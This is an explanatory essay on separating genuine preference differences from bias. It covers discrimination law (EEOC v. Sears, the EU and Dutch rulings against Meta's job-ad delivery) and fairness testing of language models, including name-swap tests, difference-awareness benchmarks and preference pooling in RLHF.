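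Someone also has to decide what counts as adequate information. A video can inform patients or persuade them to have an operation, and there is no correct rate of surgery that would show which it did. Ibrahim and colleagues counted operations, but more operations are an improvement only if the patients who had them were glad they did.

Finally, the test doesn't determine who should pay for the better options. In the invented results, 6 points of the gap close when women get better information, which a job board could provide cheaply. Another 6 close only with childcare and a trial shift, which the employer or the state would have to provide. A regulator could reasonably hold the board responsible for the first 6 points and still allow it to show the ad to fewer women until someone else provides the childcare.

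## Who has to prove that a gap comes from preferences?

A court has to decide a case even when the evidence about preferences is ambiguous, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. In the invented job board example, a judge who didn't know how many interested women the records had missed could attribute anywhere from 0 to 13 points of the 20-point gap to interest. Because of that uncertainty, the women would lose if they had to prove unfair treatment, and the board would lose if it had to prove that interest explained the gap.

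### The Sears case

In 1979 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, sued the retailer Sears, Roebuck. It accused Sears of keeping women out of commission sales jobs between 1973 and 1980. Salespeople on commission mostly sold expensive goods such as furnaces, roofing and large appliances, and usually earned more than the hourly staff who sold clothing and cosmetics. The trial court ruled for Sears in 1986, and the Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the decision in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears, Roebuck & Company* (1988).

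The EEOC relied almost entirely on statistics. Its expert sampled the application forms of 33,000 rejected sales applicants at 33 stores and compared them with the people Sears had hired. He estimated that women made up 61.1% of applicants for full-time sales jobs. After adjusting for age, education, the job applied for and three kinds of experience, he expected women to get 37.2% of the full-time commission jobs. According to the majority, their actual share was 9.9% in 1972 and 31.1% in 1975.

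The application form didn't distinguish commission sales from other sales, so the expert assumed that anyone open to sales work was applying for every commission job in the store. The trial judge considered this one of the most serious flaws in the analysis. The judge also objected that the EEOC had left out applicants' interest. The EEOC replied that the job applied for and the experience variables were closely correlated with interest, but gave no evidence.

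Sears disputed the assumption that men and women were equally interested and qualified, but didn't produce a rival analysis of its hiring records. Its managers testified that they had tried to recruit women for commission sales with little success, because women disliked the pressure, the financial risk and what they saw as cut-throat competition. Sears also presented national opinion polls going back to the 1930s and surveys of its own staff. The staff surveys have the same weakness as a click log, because they mostly describe people the company had already sorted into jobs. The judge still accepted them as a good indication of what female applicants wanted.

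Two historians of women's work testified on opposite sides. Rosalind Rosenberg, for Sears, said that women's upbringing and family responsibilities had given many of them different goals at work, so nobody should assume equal interest. Alice Kessler-Harris, for the EEOC, said that women had taken better-paid "men's" jobs whenever employers opened them, as in wartime. Her written testimony also attributed women's absence from such jobs entirely to employers. Rosenberg rebutted that claim with passages from Kessler-Harris's earlier work. The judge gave little weight to the EEOC's experts on women's interests, who had studied small samples and knew nothing specific about Sears.

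### How much interest would have to explain

Neither side had to say exactly how large the difference in interest was, but a rough calculation is possible. Let *p* be women's share of the applicants, and suppose that men are *r* times as likely as women to want the job. If Sears treated interested applicants alike, women's share of the hires would be

*p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

The table shows how large *r* would have to be to produce the real hiring figures.

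| Women's share of full-time commission hires | Ratio needed, starting from all applicants (61.1% women) | Ratio needed after the EEOC's adjustments (37.2% women) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% (1972) | 14.3 | 5.4 |
| 31.1% (1975) | 3.5 | 1.3 |

These figures are approximate because the applicant shares are averages for 1973 to 1980, and the EEOC's adjustments may already capture some of the difference in interest. Even so, the defence is much easier to believe for 1975 than for 1972. A man might well have been 1.3 times as likely as a similarly experienced woman to want to sell furnaces, but a ratio of 5.4 would need much stronger evidence than managers' recollections.

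The EEOC tried something similar for promotions at Sears. It assumed that men were 1.5, 2 or even 3 times as interested as women, and argued that a disparity still remained. The majority answered that the true ratio might be higher than three, and expected the EEOC to rule that out. Judge Richard Cudahy, who dissented on this point, called the demand "absurd" because interest is too vague to measure so precisely. If Sears had carried the burden of proof, the same vagueness would have counted against Sears.

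### Why the defence succeeded

The EEOC had brought a disparate-treatment claim, so it had to prove that Sears discriminated intentionally. Sears only had to produce evidence that raised a genuine doubt. The appeals court had to accept the trial judge's view of the facts unless it was clearly wrong, and a choice between two reasonable readings of the evidence can't be clearly wrong. So the appeal established only that a judge could reasonably believe Sears's explanation, not that it was correct.

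The EEOC also called no woman to testify that Sears had refused her a commission job because of her sex. Cudahy thought this omission had nearly forfeited the case. The majority acknowledged that women might lack interest because they had lacked opportunities. It called this a "chicken-egg problem" and said the EEOC could have called disappointed applicants to help resolve it.

Cudahy thought the timing of the changes was more revealing. Women's share of commission jobs rose steeply in the early 1970s, and in 1974 Sears fully introduced a plan with hiring goals for women. The trial judge attributed women's growing willingness to take the jobs to more part-time work, safer pay, better day care and the example of other saleswomen. But Cudahy pointed out that three of these four changes didn't appear until 1977. The majority fairly answered part of his argument by noting that women's share nearly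 doubled between 1972 and 1973, before the plan took full effect. Even so, the early rise still lacks a good explanation based on women's preferences.

Sears's efforts also suggest that women's interest in commission sales depended partly on the terms of the job. Until 1977, commission staff could fall into deficit if they sold too little. Sears then introduced a small salary plus a 3% commission, partly to attract women. If the change did attract more women, some of their earlier reluctance was a response to terms that Sears had set and could change.

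The legal scholar Vicki Schultz argued in *Telling Stories about Women and Work* (1990) that courts treated women's job preferences as fixed before the women reached an employer, even though recruitment and working conditions help form those preferences. The historian Joan Scott objected that the trial had offered a false choice between claiming that women want the same things as men and accepting inequality as the result of differences between the sexes.

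### When intent doesn't matter

US law also recognises disparate impact claims, like the one that succeeded in *Griggs*, which don't require proof of intent. The complainant has to identify a specific practice that causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and a business necessity, a defence described earlier as a choice of which causal paths to permit. Even if the employer proves this, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

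The EEOC couldn't use this route against Sears because the trial court held that the agency had not identified any neutral policy that excluded women, and that it had given up the claim anyway.

In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court made workers prove that a practice lacked a business justification. In 1991, Congress made employers prove that the practice was necessary. But preferences usually matter at an earlier stage, where the complainant must still prove that the employer's practice caused the gap. If women don't apply because they don't want the job, the practice may not have caused it.

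European Union law shifts the burden of proof to the company sooner. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) explains that indirect discrimination depends on a practice's effects, regardless of the company's intention. Once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that there was none or offer an objective justification, which is the legitimate-aim defence that Breeze didn't use.

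| Type of claim | What the complainant must show | What the company must then do | Who loses if the evidence on preferences is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Intentional discrimination, which a large gap may suggest | Raise a genuine doubt | The complainant |
| US disparate impact | A specific practice caused the gap | Prove that the practice is job-related and necessary | The complainant, if the dispute is about what caused the gap |
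| EU indirect discrimination | Facts that suggest a practice puts one group at a disadvantage | Disprove discrimination or justify the practice | The company |

### The federal retreat in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

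An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves. But without a federal investigation, they have to find the evidence on their own, and the company that runs the ad platform has most of it.

The retreat from disparate impact makes complaints about job ads harder to pursue through the EEOC. Real Women in Trucking (2022), an advocacy group, asked the agency to investigate Meta for systemic gender and age discrimination in Facebook job ads. If the EEOC won't rely on disparate impact, it can act on such a complaint only by proving disparate treatment. Deliberately treating people differently by sex can be enough, even without hostility towards women. An algorithm that uses gender as an input is therefore easier to challenge than one that produces the same audience from browsing history. It is also disputed whether employment law covers a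 platform that only delivers job ads.

Some states still allow legal challenges based on discriminatory effects. California extended its employment regulations to automated decision systems in October 2025. The regulations cover disparate impact and list targeting job ads as one use of such systems. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. Both are aimed mainly at employers and those who act for them, so anyone suing a platform would have to show that the law applies to platforms.

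### The Dutch ruling on Meta

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had advised Breeze, ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary discriminated indirectly by gender when it showed job ads to Dutch Facebook users. The campaign group Global Witness had brought the case with the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann. Global Witness's test ads had reached mostly men or mostly women, depending on the job.

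According to their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute held that the tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination and that Meta had failed to refute it. It also held that Meta, as a service provider, had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotyped users and to neutralise the effect.

The Global Witness tests couldn't separate users' preferences from the algorithm's mistakes. This ambiguity hurt Meta because the Institute expected the company to resolve it, whereas similar ambiguity had helped Sears. The cases also differed in other ways, including the need to prove intent in the American case, so the burden of proof doesn't explain the whole contrast.

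Evidence of a skewed audience isn't always enough to win such a case. In Anadolu Agency's October 2026 interview *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, said the tests had also shown differences between age groups. But the Institute didn't find age discrimination.

Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor said that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses data such as age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which ad. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta did not refute the suggestion that using gender could promote stereotyping. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, notes that Meta had earlier defended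 itself by pointing out that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. But the complaint was about what Meta's own program does after an advertiser has chosen a broad audience, which a restriction on advertisers doesn't cover.

Meta's acknowledgement makes it unclear why the Institute called the discrimination indirect. Unlike Breeze, which had no data on ethnicity, Meta has data on gender. The boundary between direct and indirect discrimination is uncertain even for programs that never receive such data. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) discusses a recruitment program that penalised characteristics associated with women. This would probably be indirect discrimination, but it could be direct if those characteristics were "inextricably linked" with sex, as the EU's Court of Justice has held that pregnancy is. The classification matters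 for a defence based on preferences, because EU law allows a general justification only for indirect discrimination. If a court decided that Meta discriminated directly, evidence that women click less on ads for mechanic jobs would probably not help Meta.

### The French decision and what followed

France's equality watchdog, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. According to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025), the watchdog found that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender and classified this as indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its delivery of job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to respond with measures. Meta rejected the decision and,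 according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*, said it was assessing its options.

Neither body can fine Meta. In the October 2026 interview, Bannor called the Dutch ruling a precedent because an equality body had held a large technology company to a duty of care. She reported no change to the algorithm, however. The decisions may have more effect as evidence in a later court case than they have had so far on who sees job ads.

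### What a platform would have to show

In an American disparate-treatment case, a platform might need little more evidence than Sears presented. Surveys showing that fewer women want to be mechanics, along with credible testimony about how the system works, could raise enough doubt if the complainant's only evidence was a skewed audience. In a disparate-impact case, the platform could use the same evidence to dispute that its algorithm caused the gap. It would be safer with data from its own users, since a complainant with good statistics could otherwise persuade the court that national surveys are weak evidence of what those users prefer.

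A European platform would need to prove more, starting with how large the difference in preferences is. Men made up about 91% of the audience for Global Witness's mechanic ads. Suppose the platform shows such an ad at random to equal numbers of men and women, and men apply three times as often. If it then delivered the ad in proportion to interest, the audience would be 75% male. The difference in interest doesn't explain the other 16 percentage points, and the Breeze ruling suggests that a platform may not amplify its users' preferences.

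The platform would also have to show that it serves interested women as well as interested men. It could show the ad to randomly chosen users, then check how many of those who applied would have been shown the ad by its usual system. If that system would have reached 80% of the male applicants but only 40% of the female ones, it would be failing women who want the work, even if it predicted women's average interest correctly. These women would miss the ad because other women rarely click on it, so the system would be acting on a third-party preference.

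In Europe, a platform with good results on both tests might still have to justify the remaining gap, because it could disadvantage women. The platform would have to show, among other things, that no less harmful method would serve the same aim. Meta would find this difficult because it already adjusts the delivery of job ads in the United States through its Variance Reduction System. It could argue that the system's harm to advertisers and users outweighs the benefit, citing the higher costs and smaller audiences that Imana, Shen and colleagues measured when they tested it. A regulator might then ask whether Meta had tried removing gender from the algorithm's inputs or setting aside part of each budget for random delivery.

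A good reason to put this burden on a large platform is that outsiders can't run most of these tests, and a platform that could win by leaving the evidence ambiguous would have little incentive to collect any. But the burden can also lead to mistakes. A small job board may never have enough applicants to prove that a real difference in interest explains its gap. Its easiest way to avoid a complaint may be to equalise the audience for every ad, including ads for jobs that men and women would want at different rates even if they were fully informed and free to choose.

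## How can the two be told apart in language models?

A conventional recommender uses records of what people have done to predict what they want. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rank posts or give advice without those records, using patterns it learned in training. Its results can therefore differ between groups even when it uses no information about users' preferences.

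### Ranking posts without readers

Pagan and colleagues had three models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) choose ten posts at a time from pools of 100. The pools came from 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, gender, race, income, ideology and four other characteristics in a survey. Earlier researchers usually guessed such characteristics from people's posts or profiles, which risks circular results because the same wording can influence both the guess and the ranking.

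The researchers gave the models six objectives, such as finding informative, popular or controversial posts. They also varied the input, which ranged from only the text of each post to the text plus data about the author's account, the post's likes and retweets, and the author's survey answers. Every combination of objective and input used the same pools of posts, so differences between conditions can't come from the posts.

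The three models produced disparities from text alone. All tended to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, especially about news and social concerns. Under a neutral instruction, the share of such posts was 27.6 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. The models over-represented authors aged 65 or over by 3.5 points on average and under-represented those aged 25 to 34 by 2.7. All three under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Claude and Gemini favoured men's posts, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women's.

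Differences in what people post about explain part of the age gap. News and social concerns made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of posts by those aged 18 to 24, so a model that tends to pick news will favour older people even if it has no data on age.

Pagan and colleagues then tested how much such differences in content could explain. They found 78 statistically significant links between authors' characteristics and the models' choices, and recalculated them while holding topic, length, sentiment and other features of the text constant. The median link became 32.8% weaker, 25 links were no longer significant, and three reversed direction.

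That third may not be harmless, because holding topic constant removes the effect of the models' tendency to pick news, which may itself be the problem, much as the diploma requirement was at Duke Power. The remaining links may not be discrimination, since they could come from unmeasured features of the writing rather than from any inference about who wrote the post. When the researchers asked the models to guess authors' characteristics from single posts, two models mostly refused, and Claude's apparent success came largely from choosing the most common category. A model might still use information that it doesn't report, and Pagan and colleagues describe their analysis as descriptive rather than causal.

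Data on likes and audiences generally widened the disparities because they carried past inequalities in attention into the new rankings, as in the feedback loops described earlier. Adding the authors' survey answers to these data changed little, so a platform that only withheld such information would leave most of the disparity in place. The main source of the disparity depended on the objective. When the models selected controversial posts, 72% of the total disparity came from the text and 15% from the platform data. When they selected engaging posts, 29% came from the text and 58% from the platform data.

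### Is news a fair standard?

Nobody read the chosen posts, so readers' preferences can't explain the disparities in the experiment. A platform that thinks its own readers want news could check by showing them random posts and asking which ones they would want in their feeds.

Suppose the model picks 15% of news posts and 7% of other posts, whoever wrote them, while a ranking that matched readers' wishes would pick 11% and 9%. These rates are invented, but the table combines them with the real shares of news in older and younger authors' posts.

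| | Chosen from authors aged 65 or over | Chosen from authors aged 18 to 24 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ranking | 10.9% | 8.2% | 2.7 points |
| A ranking that matches readers' wishes | 10.0% | 9.3% | 0.7 points |

Readers' preferences would explain 0.7 of the 2.7 points, and the model would add the other 2. The younger authors would presumably like more readers, so for them even the 0.7 points come from the preferences of a third party, the readers.

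Whether news deserves priority also depends on what the feed is for. Favoring news is reasonable in a feed of informative posts but a poor choice in one meant to keep friends in touch, especially as the models tended to pass over posts that mentioned other users.

The informative objective has a reasonable aim, but average disparities were about three times as large under it as under the engaging or popular objectives. A platform could look for a less unequal way to serve that aim. For example, it could use readers' answers to decide how much news to include, and have the model rank posts only within each topic.

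### Changing only a name

When a woman asks a chatbot for advice, she lives with the outcome, so her own preferences matter most. The usual test is to send the same request under different names or stated identities and compare the answers. Like the paired profiles on Chinese job boards, this changes only a label, not the things in a person's life that gender or ethnicity has affected.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran an early large-scale test of this kind. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the opening messages of real chats as if the user had a different first name, then used another language model, GPT-4o, to compare the answers. Its ratings showed no significant difference in quality by gender or race. In random chats, the share of answer pairs that reinforced a harmful gender stereotype, minus the share that reversed one, was below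 0.1%. It was above 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o about gender stereotypes (correlation 0.86) but less about racial ones (0.34 to 0.75), so the results on race are weaker evidence.

One request in the study asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning varied with the user's name. Suppose 70% of women who send this request mean education and 70% of men mean engineering. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, a chatbot that guesses from the name will be right 70% of the time, while one that always gives the same answer will be right half the time. But guessing from the name gives the wrong answer to every woman who means engineering. The chatbot could serve everyone by asking what "ECE" stands for.

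Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that personalising by group may give users more of what they want on average, but also that a name doesn't reliably show which group someone belongs to. Restaurant recommendations are harder to judge than the "ECE" example because the models sometimes suggested an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name, which could be welcome or a stereotype.

*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes newer tests that check whether a change in the recommendations serves one group worse, not just whether the list changes. These tests require an accurate measure of what people want.

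A chatbot company could test for such preferences with a version of the envy test. It could give users with Asian names two lists of restaurants, one made with their name and one without, and ask which they prefer without revealing which is which. If most preferred the list made without their name, the company could not justify the difference by users' preferences. If most preferred the other list, the difference would partly reflect what they want, though the remaining users would still be getting recommendations based on a stereotype.

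### Newer models and other signals

Results from newer models depend heavily on how the test signals a person's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had been treated illegally. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender, so different preferences couldn't justify different answers. They signalled the user's group through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement.

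Tonneau and colleagues measured how each signal changed the answers compared with no signal. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, while the changes for users of the same race had a correlation of about 0.66 across different types of signal. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some signals and white users with others. A test that uses only names could therefore miss a disparity that appears when people write in African American English, or find one in the opposite direction. But dialect also changes the wording of the question, so the model may be responding to particular phrases rather than to race.

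Names can also be a weak signal of ethnicity. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), four models guessing job candidates' ethnicity from the name alone identified Arab candidates in 93.5% of answers but Black candidates in only 45.8%. If a model rated Black candidates five points lower whenever it recognised their ethnicity and treated them equally otherwise, a name test would show a gap of only about 2.3 points.

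This makes negative results harder to interpret. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran compared cases in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the models to rank the cases instead of rating them had about as large an effect as changing the names.

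Any personal detail, whatever group it points to, may also change a chatbot's reply. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) describes a way to account for this in replies to people in distress. The researchers add a sentence such as "I'm Muslim" to each post, and create other versions with a majority identity ("I'm Christian") or an unrelated detail ("I'm a teacher"). If the reply changes in the same way for the teacher as for the Muslim user, religion probably isn't the reason.

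### When groups should get different answers

A model can also serve people badly by ignoring a real difference between them. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward treating every group identically. One of these tests assumes that people should be equally willing to date someone of any age or gender. Applied strictly, that standard would ignore the preferences of a woman who dates only men.

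Wang and colleagues built eight tests of what they call difference awareness, with 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four of the tests concern facts, such as whether US law lets a synagogue restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, which it does. The other four concern values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts.

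They score each model in two ways:

difference awareness = *A* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *F*).

*A* is the number of the 1,000 "different" questions on which the model picks the right group, and *F* is the number of the 1,000 "same" questions on which it wrongly picks a group. A model that always treats groups the same scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that picks the right group on every "different" question but also picks a group on every "same" question scores 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness.

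GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on popular older tests but rarely above 0.75 on these tests of difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness further. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were over-represented in an occupation, but answer that neither sex was when told to avoid bias.

The tests of fact are hard to dispute, but someone who opposes affirmative action would mark some of the value questions differently. Wang and colleagues accept this and suggest that people use only the tests whose values suit their purpose.

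Newer models still tend to default to equal treatment. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the four tests of values to ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi K2.6. They got better results by having a model first decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, and only then answer. This method produced the highest difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The models can apparently often recognise when a difference matters, but don't use that judgment when they answer in one step. However, correcting a model's first decision didn't always improve its final answer, so the method is unreliable.

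Small differences in these scores mean little. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave fairness tests to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 22 formats. The formats differed only in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers and whether the model gave its answer before its reasons. For a typical model and topic, the format accounted for about 90% of the variation in difference awareness between runs. Some models moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom when the format changed.

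*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes removing irrelevant signs of identity from a question, generating the main answer, and then adapting only its style to the user. Someone still has to decide which signs are irrelevant. A user's religion doesn't affect how to fix a tap, but it may matter for a dinner recipe. Even then, the chatbot would do better to ask what the user eats than to infer it from their religion.

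### Pooling people's preferences

Developers also use human preferences to train language models. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they choose. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The usual formula is

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r* is an answer's score.

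Suppose 80% of raters choose answer A with probability 0.9, and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.2. A single reward model learns from the pooled rate,

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76,

and scores A about 1.2 points above B. A model trained on the smaller group alone would score A about 1.4 points below B. With strong enough training on the pooled scores, the language model will give answer A nearly every time.

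The table shows how often people would get the answer they would choose under different policies.

| Policy | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Give A to the larger group and B to the smaller | 90% | 80% | 88% |

The raters' disagreement is a real difference in preferences, but the 70-point gap in the first row is system bias, because it exists only when everyone gets the same answer. Serving both groups well means giving them different answers, which a name-swap test would count as bias if the groups were men and women.

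Collecting more data from the same mix of raters wouldn't help. The pooled model would favour B only if the smaller group grew to more than 57% of the raters.

Tastes rarely divide neatly by gender, however. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and 30% of the women and 10% of the men favour B over A. If everyone gets A, 83% of men and 69% of women get the answer they would choose, even though the reward model has no data on gender. Training separate reward models for men and women would change nothing, because most women also favour A. Training separate models for people with different tastes would raise the figures to 89% for men and 87% for women.

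### Separate models and the worst-off group

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who favoured concise, detailed or technical answers. They sorted the raters into three clusters by the answers they had preferred and trained a reward model for each cluster. These models predicted 67.9% of choices correctly, compared with 46.9% for a single model, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

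The experiment is weak evidence that pooling harms minorities. The simulation assigned 20 raters to each group, even though the paper calls one of them the majority. The single model also did worse than chance, so almost any sensible alternative would have done better.

Developers who want one language model for everybody can instead try to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. A method called MaxMin-RLHF trains a reward model for each group *u* and then looks for the language model that maximises

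min_u E[*r*_u(answer)] − β × (distance from the original model).

The last term limits how far training can change the model. If we ignore that term and measure service by how often people get the answer they would choose, the best policy in the 80/20 example is the coin toss. It raises the smaller group from 20% to 50% but lowers the larger group from 90% to 50%.

Real reward scores make it harder to say who is worst off. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers' scores. Adding five points to every score for one group would change none of the model's predictions, but it could change which group has the lowest average.

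A small group may also supply too few comparisons to train a good reward model of its own. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) shows this with film reviews, where an artificial majority preferred positive text and a minority preferred concise text. MaxMin-RLHF came close to parity only when the minority made up about 20% of the raters. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a common set of traits from all the raters, and uses each group's data only to estimate how much weight that group gives each trait. Its win rate was up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's. It helps most when the groups share many values, because the majority's comparisons are then also evidence of what the minority wants.

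### Equal accuracy for every group

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a fairness rule to the training of a single reward model. Let *q* be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer a rater actually chose. Their version of demographic parity requires *q* to have the same average, within some tolerance, in every group *S*:

E[*q* | *S* = *i*] = E[*q* | *S* = *j*].

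The rule they call counterfactual fairness is

E[*q* | *S* = *i*, *U* = *k*] = E[*q* | *S* = *j*, *U* = *k*] for every *k*,

where *U* is a characteristic that may legitimately affect the answers, such as age. This is conditional parity under another name, since it compares different people of the same age and uses no causal model.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a set of comparisons that includes data on the raters' backgrounds. They used a test whose questions invite stereotyped answers when the context is ambiguous. The parity rule reduced the bias score of Google's Gemma 2 2B on these questions from 14.7 to 6.8, and the conditional rule reduced it to 10.6, with little change in accuracy. Two other small models also improved. But they compared the results with the original language models, not with ordinary reward models trained on PRISM, so the extra training may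 account for some of the improvement. The test also measures stereotyping, not whether the system serves different groups of raters equally well.

Both rules concern how well the reward model predicts people's choices, not which answers people get. A model can therefore satisfy both rules for two groups with opposite tastes, as long as it can tell the groups apart. Problems arise when it can't, or when one group's choices are harder to predict.

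Suppose a reward model can't distinguish the two groups in the 80/20 example and gives answer A a probability of *p*. The average *q* is then 0.1 + 0.8*p* for the larger group and 0.8 − 0.6*p* for the smaller. These are equal only when *p* is 0.5, so strict parity would require the model to score A and B the same, discarding both groups' preferences.

If the model distinguishes the groups and predicts their true probabilities, the average *q* is 0.82 for the larger group and 0.68 for the smaller, because the smaller group's choices are less consistent. To reach parity without changing its predictions for the smaller group, the model would have to lower its predicted chance that the larger group chooses A from the true 90% to 72.5%.

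Equalising accuracy is easier to defend when the model is less accurate for a group because it was trained on too few of that group's comparisons. A developer could test whether this is the cause by collecting more comparisons from the group and asking some raters to judge the same pairs twice. If accuracy stays low and the raters often reverse their own choices, better training is unlikely to close the gap.

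Conditional parity can preserve real differences if *U* records people's tastes, but it may then also allow differences it should catch. In the example where 30% of women and 10% of men favour B, suppose *U* records whether a person tends to favour A or B. The pooled reward model passes because it predicts equally well for men and women with the same taste. The language model trained on it still gives everyone A, and the 14-point gap in how well it serves men and women remains.
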